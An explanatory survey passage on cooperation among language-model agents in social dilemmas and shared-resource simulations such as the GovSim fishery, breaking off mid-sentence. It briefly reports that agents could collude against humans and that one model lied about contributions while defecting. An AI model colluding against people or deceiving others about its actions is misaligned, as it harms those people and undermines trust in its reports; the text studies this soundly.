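# Cooperation, reciprocity and shared resources in populations of language-model agents

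## What problem do these agents face, and what counts as cooperation?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant does better by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do. Fishers who share a lake face one, and so do neighbours who could each leave the upkeep of a common road to the others. Economists, biologists and political scientists have studied social dilemmas for decades, with people or simple computer programs as the players. In the 2020s researchers began to use language-model agents as players too. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A language-model agent is a language model whose output counts as an action, such as a catch, a donation or a refusal.

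Cooperation here refers to what agents do, regardless of any motives they may have. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) count agents as cooperating when their actions lead to mutual benefit even though they could have gained at others' expense. Which action is cooperative depends on the game.

### Four games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to bring about cooperation among language models. It uses the payoffs below, with the first player's payoff listed first.

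| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the second defects, the first earns 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting earns more either way (game theorists call it a dominant strategy), so two players who reason like this earn 1 each when they could have earned 2 each by both cooperating.

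In a public goods game a whole group faces the same conflict. Each of *n* players receives *y* tokens and puts some number *g* of them into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and shares it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. A player's payoff is

*y* − *g* + *a* × (sum of all contributions),

where *a* is what one contributed token returns to each member. The game is a dilemma when *a* is below 1 and *n* × *a* is above 1: a token then returns less than itself to its giver and more than itself to the group. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave each of four players 20 tokens and set *a* at 0.4, which amounts to multiplying the fund by 1.6 and dividing it by four. If all four contribute everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the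 fourth nothing, the fund pays 24 to everyone and the free rider, who still has the original 20, goes home with 44. A lone contributor ends up with 8.

A common-pool resource is a shared stock that anyone can take from and that shrinks or collapses if users take too much. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) simulates a fishery in which a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. The sustainability threshold is the largest total harvest that leaves the next month's stock no smaller. When the lake is full, the threshold is 50 tons, or 10 tons for each of five fishers. At that rate, each fisher lands 120 tons in a year. If each tries to take 12 tons a month instead, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 and then 40, and the third month's catch empties the lake. Each fisher has then landed a total of 32 tons.

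In the donor game, players have no chance to repay a partner who helps them. In each round one player, the donor, can pay a cost *c* to give another, the recipient, a larger benefit *b*. In Vallinder and Hughes's version, players start with 10 units, the recipient gets twice what the donor gives up, and no two players meet twice. A player who gives one unit in one round and receives two in the next gains 1 unit overall. A player who only receives gains 2, and one who only gives loses 1.

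### Why a commons differs from a common fund

In the public goods game, nothing carries over between rounds. A player who contributes nothing starts the next round with the same 20 tokens and the same multiplier, and so loses by free riding only if the other players react. In a commons, the stock does carry over, so overharvesting destroys the harvester's own future income along with everyone else's. As Piatti and colleagues observe, even a purely selfish agent that cares about long-term reward has to weigh its present catch against later ones. A fisher alone on the lake would limit the catch to 50 tons a month out of self-interest.

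With five fishers, whether restraint benefits a fisher depends on what the others do. Suppose each takes 10 tons a month, but one takes 11 in the first month. The second month then starts with 98 tons. If everybody now takes 10, the shortfall doubles every month. The stock falls to 96, 92, 84, 68 and then 36 tons, which is less than the group's usual catch, so the seventh month is the last. The extra ton ends the fishery, and the fisher who took it catches over 50 tons less that year than if everybody had kept to 10 a month.

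But the group might repair the damage by taking only 48 tons in the second month, after which the lake fills up again. Each fisher gives up 0.4 ton to do this, so the one who overfished still comes out 0.6 ton ahead. If the others are emptying the lake anyway, they will catch whatever fish an agent leaves. So restraint can serve a selfish agent when the others also hold back and won't make up for its excess, provided that enough months remain for the loss from overfishing to outweigh the gain.

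A known last round weakens that proviso. In the final month, fish left in the lake are worth nothing to the fishers. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a similar commons, the group total is highest when everyone holds back until the last round and then extracts heavily. That final grab alone harms nobody in the game, but expecting it gives each fisher a reason to grab earlier. A ton left in the lake in month 11 becomes two tons in month 12, of which each of five grabbing fishers gets 0.4, so a selfish fisher prefers to take the ton in month 11. If everyone expects the lake to be empty after month 11, the same calculation applies in month 10, and so on back to the start. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and it undermines cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in the same way. Experimenters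 who want cooperation to remain possible therefore keep agents from knowing which round is last. Vallinder and Hughes did not tell their agents how many rounds they would play, and Tewolde and colleagues let a weighted coin decide after each round whether another would follow.

The last-round grab also shows that cooperating does not always give a group the best result. A group that barely fishes preserves its lake but forgoes most of the harvest. In one of the other games that Willis and colleagues use, the players avert a disaster once half of them contribute, and any further contributions are wasted. Researchers therefore often report several measures. Survival time is the number of periods the resource lasts in a run, and survival rate is the share of runs in which it lasts to the end. Welfare efficiency is the group's total payoff, scaled so that 0 is the worst total possible in the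 game and 1 is the best.

### Reciprocity and reputation

Selfish players can sustain cooperation when their conduct affects how others treat them later. In direct reciprocity, one player helps another because that same player may help in return. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous around 1980 with computer tournaments in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. A strategy called tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move, did particularly well.

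Whether an agent does better by cooperating with such a partner depends on δ, the chance that another round follows. With the payoffs in the table above, steady cooperation earns 2 per round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). Steady defection earns 3 once and 1 per round after that, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well if δ is one half or more.

Strangers who will not meet again can still cooperate through indirect reciprocity, in which a player helps someone because others who learn of it are then more likely to help the helper. This works through reputation, which is what a player is told about another's past conduct before deciding how to treat that player. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) modelled reputation as a single number. A player's image score starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps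 and falls by one when the player refuses. Each player has a cut-off and helps only recipients whose score is at least that high. In one simulation, 100 players with various cut-offs left offspring in proportion to their earnings. After 166 generations, the only remaining strategy was to help anyone with a score of zero or higher.

For cooperation of this kind to hold, donors must know enough about recipients. The condition is

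*qb* > *c*,

where *q* is the probability that the donor knows the recipient's score, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *c* the cost to the donor. A simplified calculation shows where it comes from. Among players who help everyone except known defectors, a cooperator receives *b* and pays *c* for each pair of turns. A defector pays nothing but receives *b* only when the donor is ignorant of its record, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. The cooperator does better if *b* − *c* exceeds (1 − *q*)*b*, and that rearranges to *qb* > *c*. If the benefit is twice the cost, donors must know the recipient's record more than half the time.

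Even then, image scoring is vulnerable to players who help everybody, including known defectors. These players are second-order free riders, because they cooperate but leave it to others to punish free riders. Under image scoring, a player who punishes a defector by refusing to help loses a point of reputation. When there are no defectors, indiscriminate helpers earn exactly as much as discriminating ones, so they can become common by chance alone. Defectors can then return and prosper. When Nowak and Sigmund added occasional random changes of strategy to their simulation, they observed endless cycles in which defectors gave way to discriminating players, discriminating players to indiscriminate helpers, and indiscriminate helpers to defectors.

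Later theorists repaired the rule by also considering the recipient's reputation when judging an act. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) found that one such norm, stern-judging, emerges from simulated evolution. Under this norm, players earn a good reputation by helping those with a good reputation or refusing to help those with a bad one, and they earn a bad reputation by doing the reverse. Players can therefore punish those with a bad reputation without damaging their own. However, a donor has to know both what the recipient did and to whom.

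### What people do

Experiments with agents build on earlier work about humans, the oldest of which is an argument without data. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal receives all the proceeds, nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 from extra overgrazing, because all the herdsmen share that loss. Each therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin proposed private property where fences are possible and, elsewhere, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and fines.

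The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues coded written case studies of fisheries and irrigation systems from many countries to see how communities had actually managed them. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how much, and 18 of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems performed well. Long-lived arrangements tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, monitoring by the users or by people answerable to them, and penalties that started small and grew with repeated offences. These counts do not measure how often communities succeed, because they include only cases that someone had documented in enough detail, but they do refute the claim that ruin is inevitable. Ostrom's group also found that Hardin's prediction fits best among people who do not know one another and cannot communicate.

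For the public goods game the standard reference is Fehr and Gächter's experiment with 112 students. The students knew that there would be exactly ten periods, so backward induction predicts that selfish players contribute nothing throughout. In the punishment condition they saw each group member's contribution and could then pay to reduce that member's earnings. Each penalty point cut the target's earnings for the period by a tenth; the first cost the punisher 1 token, and ten cost 30. A selfish player would never buy one, and the prediction stays at zero. The average contributions in the last period, out of 20 tokens, were these:

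| Groups | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same four people in all ten periods | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New groups in every period | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Without punishment, people ended near the selfish prediction, though they had not started there. With punishment, contributions in the fixed groups rose almost to the maximum. The students gave the heaviest punishment to those who contributed much less than the rest of their group, even in the changing groups, where a punisher was unlikely to benefit later. Other experiments also found that contributions fall without punishment, but their results differ more on how far punishment restores them. In *Justine Effect*, contributions fell from about 11 Czech crowns to 3 over six rounds without punishment, and rose slightly to 12 with it. In *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, introducing punishment stopped the decline but did not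 raise contributions.

### What an agent is in these studies

In the newer experiments, a player is typically an agent made up of a language model, a prompt (the text that explains the rules and the current situation) and a memory (a record of earlier events that the software inserts into later prompts). In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, the prompt before each donation contains the round number, the recipient's past behaviour, both players' resources and a strategy that the agent wrote before play began. Piatti and colleagues gave all five fishers the same instructions, worded to avoid pushing them towards greed or cooperation.

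Often all agents in a group are copies of one model. Five such fishers have different experiences during a run, but they share the same training and the resulting tendencies, so they poorly represent five separate people. Tewolde and colleagues avoid this by pairing different models. Willis and colleagues depart further from the usual design by having models write a strategy in plain language and translate it into a short computer program, which then plays the game. This makes games with hundreds of players practical and lets a developer read the strategy before deploying it.

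The instructions also differ between studies. Vallinder and Hughes told agents to end with as many units as possible, while Willis and colleagues asked for either selfish or collective strategies. A cooperation rate therefore measures how a model behaves under a particular prompt.

Group behaviour begins to matter once many agents act for different users who never consult one another. Willis and colleagues give the example of an online service that limits total traffic. Each user's assistant gets more done by sending requests aggressively, but if too many do so, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants also make these decisions too fast for users to approve each one. In a similar case that has already happened, programs collecting training data for language models sent so many requests to some small code-hosting sites that the sites went down, although nobody had intended an attack.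 Testing one assistant with one user would not reveal such a problem, and tests of groups remain rare. Among the hundreds of benchmarks that popular leaderboards tracked in April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues found only two that concern several agents.

More cooperation among agents does not always benefit everyone else. Vallinder and Hughes point out that agents can also cooperate by colluding against humans.

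## Why do groups of language-model agents exhaust a shared resource?

The fishery introduced above comes from GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), a program that Piatti and colleagues published with their results and several later studies reuse. Most of the groups they tested exhausted the lake's fish, many of them in the first month. The agents might have been greedy, miscalculated how much they could take, or known the right total but failed to settle on who should take what. These explanations call for different remedies, and the details of the simulation help to tell them apart.

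### One month at the lake

The five agents are named John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke. Each fisher earns $1,000 per ton of fish, and each fisher's goal is to optimise income "in the long run over many months". The rules give no end date, although the simulation stops after 12 months.

At the start of a month, each agent privately names a catch between 0 and 100 tons. The program then carries out all five choices at once. If the agents ask for more fish than the lake holds, the program hands out tons at random until the lake is empty. A mayor announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss the figures in a group chat. Each agent then notes anything from the conversation that it should remember for planning. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and nobody can catch anything more.

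Since fishing comes before the discussion, the agents choose their first catch without having heard from one another.

The sustainability threshold for month *t* is

*f*(*t*) = the largest *x* for which *g* × (*h*(*t*) − *x*) ≥ *h*(*t*),

where *h*(*t*) is the stock at the start of the month and *g* is the growth factor. With *g* = 2, the threshold is half the stock, so it drops from 50 tons on a full lake to 40, or 8 per fisher, on a lake with 80 tons. So after any overfishing, the safe catch is smaller than it was before.

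Besides survival time and survival rate, Piatti and colleagues report each agent's total catch and the group's efficiency, which is its total catch as a percentage of 600 tons (50 tons a month for 12 months). They also report equality, which is 100% when all agents catch the same amount. The table shows what these measures would be for four groups whose members all try to take the same amount every month.

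| Monthly catch per agent | Months survived | Total catch per agent | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tons | 12 | 72 tons | 60% |
| 10 tons | 12 | 120 tons | 100% |
| 12 tons | 3 | 32 tons | 26.7% |
| 20 tons | 1 | 20 tons | 16.7% |

Equality is 100% in every row, so it reveals nothing about whether the lake survives.

A last measure, over-usage, is the percentage of catches that exceed the sustainability threshold. The printed formula compares one agent's catch with *f*(*t*), the threshold for the whole group. If the formula is taken literally, five agents could empty a full lake by catching 20 tons each, and over-usage would be 0% because no agent exceeded the group threshold of 50 tons.

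The program evidently calculates the score differently. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reran the fishery with an updated copy of the code. Five copies of GPT-4o-mini each took 20 tons, which emptied the lake, and scored 100%. That score fits a comparison of each agent's catch with its own share of 10 tons.

Claude-3 Haiku's over-usage score was 35.71% in every run of the original fishery. But each run lasted one month and included only five catches, so the score should be a multiple of 20%. Over-usage figures are therefore best compared only within the same table.

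### The results of 2024

Piatti and colleagues ran 16 models (their text counts fifteen) in the fishery and in two other settings with the same arithmetic. In the pasture setting, shepherds decide how many flocks to send onto 100 hectares of common grass, and each flock eats one hectare a month. In the pollution setting, factory owners share a river, and each pallet of goods they make pollutes 1% of the water. Each model played each setting five times, always in a group of five copies. These are the survival rates:

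| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| The other 11 models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Seven of the 11 models in the last row emptied the resource in the first month of every run. All the models in the table date from 2023 or 2024, and their makers have since replaced them, so the results are now mainly useful as a baseline.

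How a model understands the description of a setting seems to matter a good deal. Each setting had only five runs, so a single run shifts a percentage by 20 points, but GPT-4-turbo succeeded in every fishery run and in no pasture run. The incentives were identical, so a fixed level of greed can't explain the difference. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves one quantity, fish, while the other settings require an agent to relate two, such as sheep and grass. That explanation doesn't fit the results for Claude-3 Opus, which did best in the pasture and lasted only one month in every pollution run.

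Curvo and colleagues retested eight of the models in the fishery, with three runs each, and the same models succeeded and failed as before. They noticed that the first month largely decided the outcome. Groups that first took no more than about half the fish survived the year, and failure usually followed a first catch of more than 70 tons.

They also added models that the original experiment did not include. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weights model, survived all 12 months with an average catch of 119.4 tons per agent, close to the maximum of 120. Qwen-110B, the best open-weights model in the original experiment, had survived in two of five fishery runs. GPT-4o-mini failed in the first month. Japanese instructions made little difference to survival. DeepSeek-V3 again lasted 12 months, GPT-4o lasted 11 and GPT-4o-mini lasted one. But the instructions did change how much the agents caught, and DeepSeek-V3's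 total fell to 86 tons.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

To find out why some models did better, Piatti and colleagues gave each model four written tests of 150 problems and compared its scores with how long groups of that model had survived. Each R² value below is the share of the variation in survival time explained by a straight-line relationship with the test score.

| What the model had to do | R² |
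|---|---|
| Understand how the simulation works | 0.69 |
| Choose a sustainable catch, with no group discussion | 0.92 |
| Calculate the threshold when told that all agents harvest equally | 0.76 |
| Calculate the threshold after forming its own belief about the others | 0.82 |

On the second test, even the best model chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Piatti and colleagues conclude that most models fail because they can't work out how greedy actions affect the group in the long run. They also take the low scores as a sign that the better groups depended on discussion to find a limit.

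The correlations support this less strongly than they appear to. The second test asks for nearly the same decision as the simulation itself, so a close match is unsurprising. Most of the models also survive for about one month, so a handful of strong ones determine the slope of the line. Strong models tend to do better on almost any test, so these correlations can't show which skill made the difference.

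The catches are more direct evidence. When five copies of GPT-4o-mini take exactly 20 tons each, they split the whole stock of 100 tons equally, but only the 50 tons that will grow back are safe to take. A greedy agent would have reason to ask for more than its neighbours, so the equal split looks more like a mistake about how much there is to share.

The agents' own explanations do not establish why they exhaust the resource. Curvo and colleagues print two conversations in which a GPT-4o-mini agent explains a catch of 20 tons. Its explanation in one is that it thought the amount would help it get ahead, and in the other that it thought 20 tons was a good balance. A model produces such an explanation afterwards, in reply to another agent's question or complaint, and the explanation may not describe how the model chose the amount.

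A second mistake is to keep using a limit after it has stopped being safe. Curvo and colleagues' results from mixing models in one group show how this can happen. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each in the first month and the fifth takes 20. The lake then recovers only to 80 tons. The others object, and everyone agrees to take 10 tons each month, but the safe catch has dropped to 8 tons each. At 10 tons each, the stock falls from 80 to 60 and then to 20, and the fourth month's catch empties the lake.

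Four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted 3.7 months on average, close to what this calculation gives. Yet groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo had achieved the maximum catch. They may never have needed to recalculate, since nobody in those groups had overfished. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent survived the full year in every run, and temporarily cut their catches below the usual level when the lake needed to recover. Three DeepSeek-V3 agents with two GPT-4o-mini agents survived in one run in three. With two DeepSeek-V3 agents and three GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake collapsed in the first month.

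So a capable majority could make up for one careless member if the majority also responded to the state of the lake. GPT-4o-mini changed its behavior after the other agents spoke to it, but by then it had already made the first catch.

Curvo and colleagues also tested a reversed problem, in which five people share a house that becomes unlivable if the rubbish building up in it reaches 100 units. Taking out the rubbish requires time and effort from the agents. Eight of 11 models kept the house habitable for 12 months in every run, while only three of the 11 had preserved the lake. The researchers relate this to loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to obtain an equal gain.

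The improvement may have a simpler explanation that has little to do with cooperation. A model that picks high numbers without much calculation would fail the first task, because high numbers empty the lake, but pass the second, because they clean the house. Even so, the result again shows that a model's success depends on how the experimenter describes the problem.

### A moral principle or a useful number?

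If the agents misjudge the consequences of their catches, pointing out those consequences might help. Piatti and colleagues tried this with universalization, which means judging an act by what would happen if everyone did it. The idea goes back to Kant's moral philosophy, and psychologists have found that people use it to judge conduct in social dilemmas. Piatti and colleagues put one sentence into each agent's memory: if everyone takes more than a certain amount, the resource will shrink next month. The program filled in the amount.

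Across the models tested, average survival time rose by four months. The average catch per agent rose by 29 units and efficiency by 24 percentage points. The averages hide large differences, as these survival times in months without and with the sentence show:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 → 12 | 6.6 → 12 | 9.2 → 12 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 1 → 12 | 1 → 10.4 | 1 → 2.2 |
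| Llama-3-70B | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 12 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

Piatti and colleagues present the result as a benefit of moral reasoning, but the sentence also gives the models the answer to a calculation they were getting wrong. In the pasture and pollution settings, the printed wording sets a limit of 10 per agent. For the fishery, the paper gives the number as *f*(*t*), which would be 50 on a full lake and of little use to an individual fisher. The agents' behaviour suggests that they received the individual share there as well. When Curvo and colleagues added the sentence, GPT-4o-mini went from 20 tons in total to exactly 120 in every run, which is what 10 tons a month would produce.

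GPT-4o provides the best test of the two readings. In the fishery, it survived for 12 months in all five runs even without the sentence, so it needed no encouragement to hold back. It caught 71 tons per agent, or about 6 tons a month. The rules include a worked example in which five fishers catch 6 tons each, which may have influenced this choice. With the sentence, the catch rose to 117 tons. An appeal to consider others should make a cautious agent take the same amount or less, but an increase is what one would expect if the agent had learned how much it could safely take. Curvo and colleagues found almost the same increase, from 71 to 116 tons.

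Knowing the limit was not always enough to preserve the resource. With it, Llama-3-70B preserved the lake and the river but still ruined the pasture in the first month, and Llama-2-13B never improved. These models either did not connect the limit with their own decision or did not act on it. The phrase about everyone may also have helped some models see why the limit mattered.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the question "what if everyone did that?" because the sentence always contained both. Separating them would require giving one group of agents only the number, for example by stating that each fisher can safely take 10 tons, and another group only the question. Without that comparison, the improvement is good evidence that agents do better when they know the limit, but weak evidence that moral reasoning made them cooperate.

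### Newer models and a shared battery

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on much newer models, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Four copies of one model play households that share an energy store for 24 rounds. They don't know how many rounds they will play, and they can't communicate or see what the others have taken.

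Each household needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and has a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day, so it falls 2.75 kWh short, and the group falls 11 kWh short. A household can keep its surplus in a private battery or put some of it into the common store. At night it can switch off part of its demand and request energy from the store. The electricity grid supplies whatever is still missing, but using it counts more heavily against the household's objective. Each agent's prompt includes an instruction to keep its own service running for as long as the simulation lasts. It also includes a warning that heavy use of the store can reduce what it will hold later, but no instruction to preserve the store or cooperate.

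The store refills by

*r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/*K*)

each round, where *S* is the energy in it, *K* its capacity and *r* the rate of renewal. It refills fastest when it is half full, and hardly at all when it is nearly empty or nearly full. At the start the capacity is 60 kWh and the store holds 30, so it begins at its most productive level.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied *r* but kept the households' needs fixed to compare plenty with scarcity, a comparison that GovSim lacks. They measured the reserve gap, which is how far below half full the store ended each round on average, on a scale from 0 (never below half full) to 1 (always empty). The columns give the most that the store could renew in one round, against a shortfall of 11 kWh.

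| | 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Calculated selfish use, patient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calculated selfish use, less patient | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

All three models preserved the store as long as renewal could cover what they needed, and drew it down when it could not. In the scarcest condition, 29 of 30 runs ended with the store practically empty. In the first 12 rounds, the groups requested 1.04 to 1.48 times the most the store could renew. This left them short later, and over 93% of the energy they had to take from the grid fell in the second half of the run.

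To avoid this, the group had to find only 1.83 kWh per round beyond the 9.17 kWh that was renewed, or just under half a kilowatt-hour per household, by switching something off or contributing some of its surplus. However, the prompt told the agents to limit cuts in demand, which may have pushed them to draw on the store.

The bottom two rows of the table come from a calculation without language models. Each household pursues only its own long-run service, and the calculation searches for choices that no household could improve on alone. When households value service in the next round at 95% of service now (a discount factor of 0.95), they preserve the store. At 0.90, they drain it about as badly as Grok-4.3 did. A separate calculation, which chose one policy for the whole group's benefit, also preserved the store, so the losses were avoidable.

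Selfishness alone is therefore a poor explanation for these results. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the outcome a coordination failure, in which the agents decided separately and all ended up worse off than they could have been. They compare the groups to impatient optimisers but say they haven't measured impatience inside the models. Poor planning or an incomplete understanding of how the resource renews itself could produce the same pattern.

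The remedy depends on which of these causes is responsible. If an agent expects the others to drain the store, its own restraint achieves little, and a way of agreeing on limits would help. If it has misunderstood the renewal rule, it would drain the store even if no one else used it. A run with a single household would distinguish the two causes, but the experiment did not include one. The calculation is also limited because it assumes that households follow fixed rules over an endless future.

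All three models drained the store even further when the experimenters made it refill quickly and raised demand to match, so the pattern did not depend on slow renewal. More computation before each answer helped Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, whose reserve gap in the scarcest condition fell from 0.455 to 0.102, but it made no clear difference to the other two models.

### Reaching the same share without talking

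If coordination is part of the problem, a shared way of dividing the resource might help agents even if they can't talk. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Theory of Scene* with copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in GovSim's three settings, with no discussion phase. Copies of one model tend to reason alike, so they can all try to take the same thing. These copies differed only in a public label, from A0 to A4.

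The method changes the steps an agent goes through before it acts. The agent first considers whether the situation already assigns each agent its own part of the work, then whether the task requires the agents to act together, take turns or divide something up. Fish that one agent takes are lost to the others, so the lake task requires division, and each agent takes the share that belongs to its label. Yuan and colleagues used the same instructions in a cooking game and a target-selection game, so the instructions can't have contained the lake's threshold.

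The table gives the average total catch of the group, out of a possible 600 units, under this method and three alternatives.

| Method | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason about the situation, then act | 226 | 129 | 109 |
| Predict the other agents' actions, then respond | 357 | 144 | 122 |
| Reject choices that rest on an arbitrary convention | 525 | 257 | 244 |
| Theory of Scene | 550 | 254 | 397 |

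In the fishery, 550 units is about 9 tons per agent a month, close to the ideal of 10. The groups lasted for 99% of the available time on average. This "survival" figure appears to be the share of the 12 rounds completed, so it isn't comparable with GovSim's survival rate. The method beat the best alternative by a small margin in the fishery and by a large margin only in the pollution setting.

Predicting what the other agents would do helped less than one might expect. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to fish heavily has a reason to fish first. If every copy of the agent makes that prediction, their own heavy fishing makes it true. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had this kind of failure in mind, but their experiment could not confirm it.

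Yuan and colleagues then removed the step about who owns what. The average catch over the three settings fell from 400 to 242 units, because the agents now divided the full stock, which is more than the resource can replace. GPT-4o-mini's catches of 20 tons may reflect the same mistake. So a clear rule for sharing helps only if the agents apply it to the right quantity. The experiment also shows that a model can find roughly the right quantity without being given the number, a question the universalization experiment left open.

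Universalization can also work without a number if agents learn from experience. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) turns it into a learning algorithm that involves no language model. The algorithm builds on Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimates of how much each action will earn in the long run and corrects them as it plays. An ordinary Q-learner updates its table whatever the other agents do, but a Kant-Q agent updates its table only when all agents have chosen the same action, so it learns how much each action earns when everyone takes it.

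For a stock *s* and a common catch *a*, the update is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) × *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here *r* is the agent's catch this month and *s*′ is the stock next month. The last term is the highest estimate for any common catch from that stock. The learning rate *α* sets how far one observation shifts the estimate, and *γ* sets how much future catches count. Suppose the lake is full and *γ* = 0.9. If everyone takes 20 tons, this empties the lake, so the estimate approaches 20. If everyone takes 10 tons every month, the lake keeps refilling and the estimate approaches 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. The agents come to prefer 10 tons without being told the threshold.

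Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that all agents' tables converge on the same values in any symmetric game, where all players have the same options and payoffs. In their experiments, Kant-Q sustained the GovSim fishery with equal catches for groups of up to 200 agents and outperformed the algorithms they compared it with. With GovSim's usual five fishers, the best steady catch, equal for all, gives each fisher 120 tons a year. The best language-model groups in the rerun by Curvo and colleagues reached the same total.

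A language-model agent is given the written rules and has one attempt. A Kant-Q agent has to learn without them over many attempts, some of which ruin the lake. It also needs all the agents to make the same choice. If five agents each picked a whole number of tons from 0 to 100 at random, they would all match about once in 100 million months. For large groups, Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore have the agents share their random choices while they explore.

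That arrangement assumes that every agent follows the algorithm. An agent that deviates from it can take more while the others hold back, and Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that Kant-Q is vulnerable to this. Groups of language-model agents have a similar weakness. When Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

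## Does talking keep a group within its limit?

Most groups that the greedy newcomer joined still lost their resource, even though members could talk to the newcomer at the end of every month. Agents are not bound by what they say in these discussions. An agent can promise to take 10 tons and then ask for 30, and the program will carry out the larger catch.

Game theorists call such communication cheap talk because sending a message does not directly affect anyone's payoff and nobody enforces what is said. According to the theory that *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises, cheap talk can convey information when the players' interests are similar enough. It can also become "babbling", in which listeners ignore the messages, so speakers have no reason to make them informative.

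### What a promise can change

Five fishers can divide a full lake's safe catch of 50 tons in many ways. Each could take 10, or four could take 8 each and the fifth 18. How much one fisher should take depends on which division the others have in mind, and they can agree on one by talking. They can also tell each other how much they intend to catch, which helps a fisher who will hold back only if the others do.

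A promise does not change the payoffs, so a player in the prisoner's dilemma still does better by defecting. A promise of restraint is also weak evidence of what the speaker will do, because a fisher who plans to overfish gains when the others hold back and so has as much reason to promise moderation as an honest fisher has. Repetition helps a little. In GovSim, the mayor announces every catch, so the others can compare it with the promise and react the following month.

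Talk should therefore work best where nobody gains by breaking an agreement, as in the stag hunt. Hunting a stag pays best but succeeds only if everyone joins in, while hunting a hare brings a smaller, safe reward. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a pilot study in which four agents could each send a single word before choosing. In groups of four different models, cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7%. In groups made up of two pairs from the same model family, it rose from 52.2% to 100%, and the average payoff rose from 17.9 to 30.

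Many language models also respond strongly to talk in social dilemmas, where purely selfish players should respond less. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) studies a game where agents decide how much to contribute to their group. Across groups of six models, average cooperation was 59% without communication and 92% when agents could send public messages. Grok's rate rose from 4.5% to 95% with full communication. Qwen's reached only 62%, and it lied while defecting.

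Cooperation also depended on who could read the messages. When agents could only message one another privately, average cooperation was 70%, and Gemini's fell to 31.5%, below the 55.5% it had reached with no messages at all. The paper's explanation is that private messages allow side deals, while public ones create norms that agents follow. GovSim's discussions are public, so talking should help most there.

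### The fishery without discussion

To measure how much talking helped, Piatti and colleagues reran their simulation without it. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo, Claude-3 Opus and Qwen-110B, the four models with overall survival rates above 10%. Without discussion, the agents overused the resource about 22% more.

That figure is hard to interpret. Piatti and colleagues do not make clear whether they mean 22% or 22 percentage points, and over-usage counts excessive catches, not how long the resource lasted. The figure also applies only to fairly capable models, because most of the others emptied the lake before their first discussion.

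To find out what the agents talked about, Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort the utterances of the more successful models into eight categories, which form three groups:

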